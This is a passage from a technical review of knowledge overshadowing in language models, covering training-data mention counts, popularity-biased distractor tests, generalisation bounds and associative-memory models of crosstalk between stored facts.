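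This formula does not include the number of rare statements, so doubling both kinds of statement would lower the bound even though P would stay the same. The formula also does not yield a logarithm, because its last term shrinks with the square root of m. It supports the direction of the effect, but the log-linear form comes only from the measurements.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* kept the total amount of training text the same while raising the ratio from 5:1 to 25:1 to 100:1. Each rare fact still appeared once per pass, so higher ratios left room for fewer rare facts. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per statement, the number of rare facts falls from about 72,000 at 5:1 to about 4,300 at 100:1. At the higher ratios, the models began to give the dominant answer sooner, but they also stopped sooner, and the error rate eventually fell to zero. The researchers attribute the quicker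 recovery to the models having fewer rare facts to learn. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean more errors. The error rate also depends on the number of rare facts and on when in training it is measured, and the law has no term for either.

Older research on rare facts looked at absolute counts. For a set of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

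To test for cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, while both models did poorly on questions that had few. Removing a fact from the training data thus lowers accuracy, but the comparison measured only whether answers were right. Counting how often the second model's wrong answers belonged to a better-known entity would reveal more about overshadowing.

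*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects in its PopQA dataset, three models scored between 15% and 19%. When a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour. A model can do that without confusing the object with another, even if it has stored nothing about the object.

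Newer work also finds errors that occur without competition from a more popular entity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which models trained on 400,000 synthetic profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical reason for errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training data lack such a fact, a model cannot work it out from the rest of the data.

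*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. The models invent information about these concepts in much the same way as they do about rare real ones. A nonexistent concept has no stored facts for a popular one to suppress, so the similarity suggests that missing knowledge is enough to explain many errors about rare things. Missing knowledge and suppression are also hard to separate in ordinary training data, because a fact with few mentions usually competes with facts that have many.

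### Mention counts in OLMo's training text

Evidence from a model with ordinary training data comes mainly from the answers by OLMo that Zhang and colleagues compared with counts from its training text, Dolma. The ratios and the tallies in the last two columns follow from their counts and from the answers they marked as wrong:

| Request | Mentions, more frequent to less frequent | Ratio | Answers that ignored the condition |
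|---|---|---|---|
| Female AI scientists | 431 to 0 | undefined | 2 of 4 |
| Male nurses | 112,177 to 5,124 | 21.9 | 1 of 5 |
| Black scientists | 120,650 to 15,204 | 7.9 | 3 of 4 |
| Homosexual marriages | 15,446 to 4,045 | 3.8 | 1 of 3 |
| Who was *not* a physicist known for relativity | 11,365 to 7,265 | 1.6 | 1 of 1 |

In each row, the condition that OLMo ignored is the less frequent one, as the theory requires. But the errors do not increase with the ratio. OLMo mostly kept to "male" when listing nurses, despite a ratio of 22:1, and ignored "not" at a ratio of only 1.6:1. One prompt per row is too little data to show a trend in either direction. Still, frequency alone does not easily explain the negation error, since 1.6:1 is below the lowest ratio in any of the training experiments. The error is more consistent with the high error rates on negation in the fine-tuning study, where something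 besides the ratio also seems to have contributed.

The counts also differ from P because they record how often two conditions, such as "male" and "nurse", occur together, while P compares the number of statements that support each answer. A sentence saying that few nurses are male adds to the count without naming a male nurse, and a biography of a woman who works on AI may add nothing if it never describes her as a female AI scientist.

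Such a count can miss relevant text. In the 431 to 0 row, OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li, so it had evidently learned about at least one woman in AI despite the count of zero. That zero therefore can't be used as the denominator of a ratio.

Kandpal and colleagues had already shown that the choice of what to count matters. They counted documents that mention only the entity in the question, or only the one in the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but when the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, only the number of documents mentioning both did. Even that count is rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

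The largest study of this kind so far counts mentions of single entities. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two newer OLMo models for the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in all. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular and used the answers to rank the entities.

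The models' rankings matched the mention counts closely, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 32 billion (1 would be a perfect match). The correlations are high partly because the sample contained only very rare and very common entities, which are easy to tell apart. Among the rare entities alone, they were 0.28 and 0.31.

Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with the mention counts overall, but only 0.10 among rare entities. They can separate a famous person from an obscure one, but they are little help in determining which of two obscure people appears more often in a model's training data. This is a problem for research that uses page views to rank obscure entities, including PopQA and many of the tests on namesakes.

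Mozafari and colleagues conclude that a model's judgements of which entities are popular come mainly from its training data. Overshadowing would require this kind of influence, because a model can favour the more frequent entity only if that frequency affected it during training. But they asked models which entity was more popular and did not ask for facts about either one. No one has yet taken a large set of real questions, counted the training documents for both the correct answer and its most frequent competitor, and checked whether the ratio of the two counts predicts the error when the count for the correct answer is held constant.

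### Changing how famous the wrong answers are

Another way to test real models is to leave the question alone and change the competition. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this with multiple-choice questions. Each has one correct answer and three wrong ones, which the researchers chose at random or by their Wikipedia page views. In the "trap" version, every wrong option is more popular than the correct one. In the reverse version, every wrong option is less popular. The accuracy on one of their four sets of questions was:

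| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The popularity of the wrong options made almost no difference for the four small open models, and Gemma even did better in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option with little connection to the question is easy to rule out. The two stronger models lost 6 to 7 points in the trap and gained about 2 in the reverse version. Popularity has a real effect here, but it is small compared with the rates in the fine-tuning experiments.

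Abdallah and colleagues argue for a much stronger bias, largely from measures that depend on how they built the test. In the trap, every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, so any mistake counts as a preference for popularity. A model that guessed at random would choose a more popular option 75% of the time. Claude reportedly chose from the more popular half of the options 50.5% of the time in the trap and answered 58.7% of the questions correctly. These rates should total at most 100%, because the correct answer is never in that half, but they total 109.2%.

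They also asked five open models the same questions without any options, and kept those that each model answered correctly. When the trap options were added, the models got only 52% of these right. So a model can answer correctly without options and then choose a more famous wrong answer from a list, which looks much like overshadowing. But showing that popularity is the cause would require the models' scores on the same questions with obscure wrong options. About 29% of the errors in the trap version were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. However, the small models in the table had nearly the same accuracy in both versions, so about as many of their answers must have changed in the opposite direction.

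## Is the popular answer a competing fact or an over-general rule?

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation, in which a model learns the dominant pattern so well that it also applies it where it is false. On this account, the popular answer comes from a rule that the shared context triggers. The term "competing fact" suggests instead that a model has stored one fact about a famous person and another about an obscure one, and recalls the wrong one. The training experiments are good evidence that a rule can override its exception, but weaker evidence that a fact about one person can override a fact about another, because most of the datasets pair the dominant answer with many different statements instead of repeating one fact.

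In 2025 Zhang and colleagues compared overshadowing with memorisation. Carlini and colleagues had found that the amount of training text that models reproduce rises with the logarithms of frequency, length and model size, and the overshadowing law has the same form. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model first memorises statements and then generalises from them, with hallucination as a by-product. But Carlini and colleagues counted copies of the same passage, while the 2025 popularity ratio is calculated from different statements with the same answer. A hundred copies of a passage help a model reproduce it but contain no pattern to extend to other questions.

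### Do agreeing gradients show over-generalisation?

For each training example, the gradient gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would most quickly alter the model's error on that example. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, measure how far examples agree with a gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For a single weight, it is

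r = (mean gradient)² / (variance of the gradient).

Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 0.02, so r = 50. Gradients of −2, 1, 2 and 3 also have a mean of 1, but their variance is 3.5 and r is 0.29. Training on the average gradient changes the weight by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it makes the model worse on one of the four examples.

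Liu and colleagues derived a formula for how much of the improvement on training data carries over to new data. For a model with one weight and n examples, it reduces to 1 − 1/(nr + 1). With 100 examples, 99% of the improvement carries over if r is 1, but only 50% if r is 0.01. The derivation assumes the model has not started to overfit. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the formula fitted closely early in training and less closely later, although the correlation remained high.

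In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that this ratio and the hallucination rate rose together when they increased the imbalance or lengthened the shared context. They concluded that overshadowing is a case of over-generalisation. However, they trained on small datasets for 40 passes, so the assumption that a model has not begun to overfit is doubtful.

A more basic problem is that imbalance raises the ratio almost automatically. Suppose m dominant statements each have a gradient of 1 for some weight, and the single rare statement has a gradient of −1. Then r = (m − 1)²/4m, which is 2.0 at a popularity ratio of 10 and 24.5 at a ratio of 100. This increase comes only from the makeup of the dataset, so r would also correlate with anything else that grows with imbalance, including the difficulty of learning the rare statement.

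This calculation would give the same result if the 100 dominant statements were copies of one sentence, because identical sentences have identical gradients. A high ratio therefore can't show whether a model has learned a general rule or one frequently repeated fact.

### The weight-decay experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change generalisation directly by increasing weight decay, a standard training technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This discourages complicated solutions and often helps a model perform better on new data. The hallucination rate went up. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but weight decay affects more than generalisation.

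Weight decay can make a model worse at learning rare items in the first place. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews and varied the weight decay. When they raised it from 0 to 1 in one comparison, the average training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, rose by a third, from 0.051 to 0.068. When they weighted every token in the vocabulary equally, regardless of how common it was, the loss rose about 2.5-fold, from 0.066 to 0.163. The models got worse at predicting rare tokens in text they had trained on, while their predictions of the most frequent tokens hardly changed.

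The same thing could happen to a rare fact in an overshadowing experiment, since the model sees it only once in each pass through the data. The hallucination rate would then rise because the model had failed to learn the exception, whether or not it had become better at answering new questions of the dominant type. The film reviews are only a partial parallel, because Pinto and colleagues studied tokens rather than facts, and accuracy per token fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of the extra loss therefore came from lower confidence in correct predictions, not from wrong predictions.

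The experiment still fits a version of the over-generalisation account. One rule can cover 100 statements, while the exception needs some weights of its own, and weight decay adds a penalty for keeping them. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, may add to the problem. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam and similar methods can give rare output tokens less probability than their frequency warrants.

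### What does the generalisation bound cover?

The generalisation bound limits the model's error on new dominant statements. With the effect of length written out in full instead of abbreviated as μ, the 2025 version is roughly

E_new ≲ E_train + 2C(1 − p)√(1 + S(L)²) + √(log(1/δ)/2m).

E_new and E_train are the errors on new and training statements, and C, m and δ mean the same as before. The value p is roughly the lowest probability the model assigns to the correct answer on any dominant statement. S(L) is the total influence of all the wrong answers, which shrinks as the relative length L grows. The symbol ≲ means the formula leaves out constant factors.

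If δ is 0.05, the last term is 0.39 for 10 dominant statements and 0.12 for 100. A longer shared context shrinks the middle term only up to a point, because the square root cannot fall below 1. Zhang and colleagues infer from the falling limit that better generalisation of the dominant answer causes more hallucination.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. An upper limit can fall while the actual error stays the same. If a limit drops from 39% to 12%, for example, the true error may have been 5% throughout. Even if the error on dominant questions falls, the error on rare questions doesn't have to rise. A model that had memorised every statement would make no mistakes on either. In the training runs of *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, the relative hallucination rate often approached 100% early on and later fell to zero, even though the popularity ratio and the length of the context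 stayed the same within each run.

The treatment of length has another problem. To derive S(L), Zhang and colleagues assume that the probability of a false answer approaches zero late in training. This is reasonable for dominant questions, which the model mostly answers correctly, but it can't hold for an overshadowed question, because the model gives the false answer.

An over-general rule is a better way to connect the dominant and rare questions. In the random-token data, the rare cue comes from the same vocabulary as the dominant cues, so only the one training statement that pairs it with a different answer distinguishes it. A model that gives the dominant answer to every unfamiliar cue will also give it to the rare cue, unless it has memorised the exception. Generalisation explains which answer the model falls back on, which is all the bound covers. A full explanation must also show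 why the model fails to memorise the exception.

A theory of the rare questions would need a separate bound for them. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, which Zhang and colleagues cite, give one for each class of examples. For class j it is

E_j ≲ (1/γ_j)√(C/n_j) + log n/√n_j,

where n_j is the number of training examples in that class and n is the total. The margin γ_j is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over its best rival on any training example of the class.

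Adding dominant examples doesn't change n_j for the rare class, and log n grows very slowly. Imbalance could still raise the rare class's limit substantially if it reduced that class's margin. Such an argument is possible, because Cao and colleagues show that with two classes, moving the boundary to widen one margin narrows the other. But Zhang and colleagues would have to show that more dominant statements reduce the rare class's margin.

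The theorem also assumes that the model classifies every training example correctly. In the overshadowing experiments, the researchers test models on questions from the training data, so each overshadowed answer is an error on a training example. That example has a negative margin, so the theorem doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues also warn that their limits may not be tight.

### Twenty-five examples or one example 25 times?

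The popularity ratio doesn't show whether the dominant statements differ from one another. Imagine two datasets that both have a ratio of 25 to 1. The first, about shops in an invented town called Corvane, lists 25 streets whose shop sells bread, each mentioned once, and one street, Mill Street, whose shop sells cloth. The second, about two bakers, contains the sentence "The baker Anna Holt was born in Lisbon" 25 times and "The baker Anna Hult was born in Oslo" once.

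| | Shops in Corvane | Two bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Different dominant statements | 25 | 1 |
| Times each one appears | 1 | 25 |
| Rare statements | 1 | 1 |
| Popularity ratio | 25 | 25 |
| Training answers a model gets right if it ignores the cue | 25 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Best answer for a cue not in the data | Bread | Unknown |

A model that ignored the street or the surname would get a relative hallucination rate of 1 on either dataset, but the reasons for ignoring them differ. The shop data support a general rule because the street name changes the answer only for Mill Street. A model can answer nearly every question without using the street name, and "bread" is a sensible guess for a street that isn't listed.

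Nothing in the baker data suggests that a third Anna was also born in Lisbon. The surname "Holt" predicts Lisbon perfectly, so a model can learn the frequent fact without learning to ignore surnames. If it also gives Lisbon for Hult, it may have relied on the words that the two sentences share, or the similar names may have similar internal representations, which could cause crosstalk between stored facts.

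A famous person and an obscure one are more like the bakers than the shops. The generalisation bound also fits the shops better, because it assumes m independent examples. Twenty-five copies of a sentence about Holt are in effect one example, and they don't show how a model would answer questions about anyone else.

### Which kind of data did the researchers use?

The 2025 experiments mostly use data like the shops example. In the formal set-up, the m dominant statements share an answer, but each has its own cue, as in the Dubai and Istanbul sample. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* uses the same design.

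The size of the 2025 datasets confirms that each set has a single exception. One set at each of the six popularity ratios gives 2 + 5 + 10 + 25 + 50 + 100 = 192 dominant statements and six rare ones. Ten sets at each ratio therefore contain 1,980 statements, the number Zhang and colleagues list for each natural-language task. The random-token data has 100 sets at each ratio and should contain 19,800 statements, but they list 11,800, which may be a misprint.

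The 2024 paper is less clear. Its formulas have only one dominant cue, B, and one rare cue, D, and Zhang and colleagues describe the random-token data in the same terms. Read literally, a ratio of 100:1 would mean 100 copies of one dominant statement, as with the bakers. The appendix gives training settings but doesn't settle whether the statements were copies. If they were, the very high error rates on random tokens would be direct evidence that one repeated fact can override another. The event tasks in the same paper appear to use different events, as the 2025 versions do.

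Two of the 2025 tasks come closer to repeating a single fact. In one, the dominant statements express "8 is less than 11" in different words, while the rare ones state that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. In the other, many sentences quote the proverb "Actions speak louder than words", and the exception requires a version that ends in "thoughts". Web text about a famous person also repeats the same fact in different words.

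But neither task isolates the effect of repetition. The proverb almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data before fine-tuning, so its count in the fine-tuning data understates the models' exposure to it. A model may also misjudge which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger because 11 is larger than 8, however common the other comparison was in its training data.

The experiments therefore apply more directly to some of the well-known errors than to others. A model that names women when asked for male nurses may be following a rule learned from many different nurses. When a model answers "Kim Jong Un" to a question about a North Korean singer, the error is more likely to come from many statements about one man. The same applies when a model credits Tay's paper to Kaplan, where one very famous paper competes with a less famous one.

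Researchers could help separate the explanations by asking about streets and names that weren't in the training data. If a model trained on the shops has learned a rule, it should answer "bread" for a new street, and its error on Mill Street would come from applying the same rule to an exception in the data. For the bakers, researchers could ask about an Anna with an unfamiliar and quite different surname. Frequent "Lisbon" answers would suggest that the model relies on the shared words, while errors only on similar surnames would suggest that it confuses the two women.

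The published experiments measure answers to the dominant and rare questions, but not to questions with new cues. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* comes close when it traces the error inside a model by replacing the rare cue with "something" to bring out the dominant answer. This method relies on the model having a default answer for the shared context, which an over-general rule would provide, but the paper doesn't report how often the replacement produces that answer.

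### Can a model overshadow facts that aren't rare?

Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing doesn't only affect rare facts, because representations of knowledge compete and a more dominant fact can suppress one that isn't rare. Their controlled experiments don't test this, because each set contains only one statement of the rare fact. The mention counts from OLMo's training text offer some support, since the conditions that the model ignored in the questions about nurses and physicists each appear thousands of times.

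These cases suggest that a model can ignore a condition even when it isn't rare. But a general association between nurses and women would produce the same error, so the cases don't show that two specific facts competed.

Hu and colleagues' probe questions provide better evidence that missing knowledge isn't always the cause. The researchers describe the error as a choice between following the constraints in the question and taking a shortcut based on a strong association from training. When the training data are imbalanced enough, the model takes the shortcut.

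The shortcut can be a general rule, as in the car-wash question, or an association with one entity, such as the link between Einstein and relativity. Hu and colleagues' model covers both, so its success doesn't show which one produced a given answer.

Kandpal et al. and Pan et al. varied how often a single fact appears, but didn't measure whether the wrong answers belonged to a more frequent entity.

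The missing experiment would train one model on 25 copies of a fact about one person and another on statements about 25 different people who share an answer. Both datasets would also include one statement about a rare person, and would use the same question and equally similar names. If both models gave the more frequent answer for the rare person equally often, the number of statements would matter more than their variety. If the model trained on copies almost never made this error, the log-linear law would describe how models handle exceptions to rules, and would explain little about why they confuse obscure people with famous ones.

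## How could crosstalk between stored facts produce a blended answer?

Crosstalk can make one fact override another without any general rule. In the simplest mathematical model of a memory, the output for a question also contains some of the answer to a similar question about a frequent fact. If the frequent fact is strong enough, its answer replaces the correct one. Training can remove this interference in the same model, so crosstalk should cause lasting errors only when the memory is overloaded or training stops too early.

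### A memory that keeps many facts in one matrix

A linear associative memory represents each question by a vector k, the key, and each answer by a vector v, the value. It adds all the facts together in a single matrix,

W = Σ aᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ,

where aᵢ is the strength of fact i. If every key has length 1, multiplying the term vᵢkᵢᵀ by the key kᵢ returns the value vᵢ. No fact has numbers of its own, because each term affects the whole matrix.

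To ask question j, we multiply W by the key kⱼ:

W kⱼ = aⱼ vⱼ + Σ aᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, where the sum covers every fact except j.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk. The dot product kᵢ · kⱼ is the similarity of two keys, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The memory gives the answer whose value best matches the output. If the values are all at right angles to each other, each answer's score is the strength of its fact times the similarity between that fact's key and the question.

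*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) argues that this is a reasonable model of parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. When the vectors for different tokens are nearly at right angles, the transformer's weight matrices behave as associative memories, and gradient descent produces weighted sums of this form.

### When does the popular answer win?

In the earlier example of the two bakers, Anna Holt is from Lisbon and Anna Hult is from Oslo. Suppose Holt's fact has a strength of 10, Hult's has a strength of 1, and the keys for their birthplaces have a similarity of 0.6.

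| Question | Score for Lisbon | Score for Oslo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Anna Holt born? | 10 | 0.6 | Lisbon |
| Where was Anna Hult born? | 6 | 1 | Lisbon |

The memory still contains the fact about Oslo at full strength, but Lisbon's score is six times as high. If a language model converted these two scores into probabilities with a softmax, the usual method, Oslo would get less than 1%. Lisbon scores higher whenever Holt's fact is more than about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as strong as Hult's. If the similarity were 0.9, Holt's fact would need to be only about 1.1 times as strong.

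Repetition and variety have the same effect in this memory. If ten different bakers were born in Lisbon, and each of their keys had a similarity of 0.6 to Hult's, each would add 0.6 to Lisbon's score, for the same total of 6. Crosstalk could therefore cause errors on both the shop data and the baker data, so equal error rates on the two would not rule it out.

The shared context may contribute to the similarity. *Birth of a Transformer* notes that the input to a weight matrix is often a sum of several vectors. Suppose a key is the sum of one vector per word, scaled to length 1, and the vectors for different words are at right angles. The similarity of two equally long questions is then the share of words they have in common, or 1 − 1/L, where L is the relative length. The questions about a famous singer and a famous leader in North Korea share six of seven words, so their similarity is 0.86.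 The question about the singer therefore gets the answer about the leader once the leader fact is about 1.2 times as strong as the singer fact. With L = 2, it would have to be twice as strong.

This would explain why a longer shared context causes more errors even in sentences of random tokens. It doesn't explain the logarithm in the law, because 1 − 1/L quickly levels off near 1. Real keys also depend on attention, which can give "singer" more weight than "a" or "in".

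The simple sum also predicts too many errors. If strength were proportional to frequency, a popularity ratio of 10 would cause an error whenever the similarity was above 0.1. Llama's relative hallucination rate on event times was 45.7% at that ratio, so it probably stores facts better than a simple sum would.

### What if the keys are unrelated?

In 1,000 dimensions, the similarity of two random keys is typically about 0.03, or 1/√1000, and is as likely to be negative as positive. An unrelated fact with a strength of 10 therefore changes its answer's score by only about 0.3, so a correct answer with a score of 1 wins easily. A single unrelated fact would typically have to be about 32 times as strong as the correct one to override it.

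Many unrelated facts together are more likely to produce a wrong answer than a single one. Suppose the memory contains 1,000 facts with a strength of 10, random keys and different answers. The highest-scoring of their answers would beat the correct one about half the time, but that answer would belong to an arbitrary fact whose key happened to be slightly similar. Random overlap can explain why a model gets an obscure baker's birthplace wrong, but not why the wrong answer comes from a baker with a similar name.

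An MLP layer can reduce crosstalk further. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) constructed one that in effect raises each similarity to a power. With a power of 5, a similarity of 0.6 shrinks to 0.08. Lisbon's score on the question about Hult then falls from 6 to 0.8, below Oslo's, so the answer is Oslo. A network that can use this method may therefore answer correctly even when keys are fairly similar.

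### How strong does a frequent fact become?

The strength ratio need not equal the popularity ratio. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) compares several ways of setting the strengths. A memory that stores every fact equally strongly fails on nearly all of them once there are too many. If strength is proportional to frequency, common facts can still be recalled, but rare ones get too little strength even when there is room for them. The best method in the paper's theory is to store roughly the d most frequent facts equally strongly, where d is the number of dimensions, and leave out the rest. Such a memory would fail on rare facts because they were missing, not because popular ones suppressed them.

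Ordinary training falls somewhere in between. Each time a fact appears, training strengthens it in proportion to the remaining error, so later repetitions add less. Cabannes and colleagues approximate each update as

new strength = a + γ / (1 + eᵃ/M),

where a is the current strength, γ is the step size and M is the number of possible answers. With a step size of 1 and five possible answers, this gives:

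| Appearances in training | Strength | Ratio to a fact that appeared once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

A popularity ratio of 100 produces a strength ratio of only 7.4, but that is still far above the 1.7 needed for Lisbon. Each tenfold increase in frequency adds about the same amount to a fact's strength, which may be where the logarithm in the overshadowing law comes from. However, the law describes how often errors occur, not how strong a fact is. The approximation also assumes that the facts barely interfere with each other.

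Facts can overlap in their answers as well as their questions. Cabannes and colleagues give an example with three facts. The second and third have similar value vectors, so the third pushes the output towards the second's answer, and together they override the first.

### Why a biography can be partly right

A biography requires many answers, and in this model each attribute is a separate contest. Suppose that the memory has a key for each combination of person and attribute, and that keys for different attributes are at right angles. The keys for the same attribute of Holt and Hult again have a similarity of 0.6. When a model writes about Hult, the scores might be:

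| Attribute | Strength of Holt's fact | Strength of Hult's fact | Score for Holt's answer | Score for Hult's answer | Whose answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 10 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | Holt's |
| Year of birth | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | Holt's |
| Place of training | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | Hult's |
| Best-known award | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 | Hult's |

The biography gives Hult the right training and award but Holt's birthplace and year of birth. The answer is blended because nothing in the memory checks that the separate answers belong to the same person. The memory did not average the two women or mistake one for the other entirely. If Hult resembled several famous bakers, different errors could come from different bakers.

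A language model is more complicated because its own earlier words become part of its input. Once it has written that Hult was born in Lisbon, the text looks more like a biography of Holt, which could make the next key more similar to Holt's. Errors might therefore come in clusters rather than one attribute at a time.

### How training can remove the interference

A matrix can store both birthplaces without any crosstalk. In two dimensions, let Holt's key be (1, 0) and Hult's be (0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.6. Instead of pairing Lisbon with Holt's key, the memory can pair it with the vector (1, −0.75). The match with Hult's key is then

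1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0,

so Lisbon scores nothing on the question about Hult, however strong Holt's fact is. Pairing Oslo with (0, 1.25) gives it a score of 1 on Hult's question and 0 on Holt's.

This works for any number of facts whose keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. There can be at most d such keys in d dimensions. The method requires larger weights when the keys are more alike. The vector for Oslo has length 1.25 here, but would need a length of about 7 if the similarity were 0.99. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it could make very similar questions harder to separate.

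Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, analysed how training finds such a solution. For two facts with different answers, let the margin m be the lead of the correct answer over the other one. At each step, the margin of fact i changes in proportion to

pᵢ / (1 + e^mᵢ) − c pⱼ / (1 + e^mⱼ),

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the frequencies of the two facts and c is the similarity of their keys. The first term comes from training on the fact itself, and the second comes from training on its competitor.

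With a frequency ratio of 10 to 1, a similarity of 0.6 and both margins at zero, the change for the rare fact is proportional to 1 − 6 = −5, so training at first makes the model worse at Hult's question. As the model learns the answer about Holt, those examples produce smaller updates, and the model starts to improve on Hult's question. If we follow the equation in small steps, the probability of Oslo falls from 50% to about 32%, then passes 50% again when the model gives Lisbon a probability of about 95% on the question about Holt.

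Cabannes and colleagues prove that the model eventually gets both answers right, however often each fact appears, as long as the keys are linearly independent. With large training steps, the frequent fact can temporarily erase the rare one, and the error on the rare fact can jump sharply. This resembles the temporary rise in errors that *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* reports, although other causes could produce the same curve. The optimiser also affects how evenly a memory learns common and rare facts, an effect that *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) investigate.

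Nichani and colleagues found a different temporary error in a simplified attention model. Their artificial task requires the model to combine a subject, such as a country, with a relation, such as "capital". During training, the model goes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which its prediction depends only on the relation. If asked for France's capital, it would predict the general distribution of capitals. This fits the 2024 definition of overshadowing almost exactly, since the subject has no effect on the prediction. But the error doesn't come from interference between stored facts, because the model has not yet learned to use the subject.

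### How many facts overload a memory?

When there are more facts than dimensions, the keys can't all be linearly independent, so some crosstalk is unavoidable. It doesn't have to cause errors, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the others. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random vectors and a different answer for each fact, the simple sum can store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², the number of weights in the matrix. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can therefore hold far more than 1,000 facts.

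Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large memories. The maximum number of facts n satisfies

d² = 2n log n,

where log is the natural logarithm. They explain the formula with a rough calculation. The correct answer scores about 1, while each wrong answer has a random score with a typical size of √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. The memory is full when this highest wrong score reaches 1.

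For 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 46,500 facts. With many more than that, no matrix of this size can answer every question correctly, however it is trained. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the simple sum works when d² is greater than 8n log n, or up to about 13,000 facts. A better storage method can therefore hold several times as many facts as that guarantee covers.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same limit with methods from statistical physics and examined how the best matrices achieve it. In the simple sum, the scores of correct answers vary widely, and some fall below those of wrong answers. The best matrices raise each correct score to just above the highest wrong scores. This suggests that in a nearly full memory, many correct answers outscore the wrong ones by only small margins. A slight change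 to a key, such as from an unfamiliar wording of the question, might then give a wrong answer the highest score.

These limits assume random keys and equally important facts, so they can't show how close a language model is to being full. The limit also falls when many questions share a few answers, as in most of the overshadowing datasets. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can then be as low as d, rather than nearly d².

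When a memory has too few dimensions for the facts it stores, it usually loses the rare ones first. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti trained small memories on five facts, where the second fact appeared half as often as the first, the third appeared a third as often, and so on. With only three dimensions, the memory learned the most frequent facts and failed on others. But they also found cases with three facts in two dimensions where training with the standard objective made the model forget the most frequent fact.

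### Memories that resemble each other

Facts about similar people probably have similar keys, so the limits for random keys may be too optimistic. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analysed memories whose keys come from a text encoder, a network that gives similar texts similar vectors. They point out that this similarity helps the memory recognise a reworded question but also causes crosstalk. But more crosstalk doesn't have to cause more errors, as long as the correct answer still scores highest.

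Subtracting the average of all keys from each one reduced the problem, because sentence vectors share a large component that otherwise dominates the crosstalk. The shared context may play a similar role in overshadowing.

*Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports that recall collapses far below the theoretical capacity when keys are similar, and argues that no training method can prevent this. That claim is too strong for linearly independent keys, as the solution for the two bakers shows. Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, studied a nonlinear memory that resembles attention. They found that correlations between features reduced capacity only slightly when the distance between stored patterns stayed the same. The distance between memories therefore seems to matter more than whether their features are correlated.

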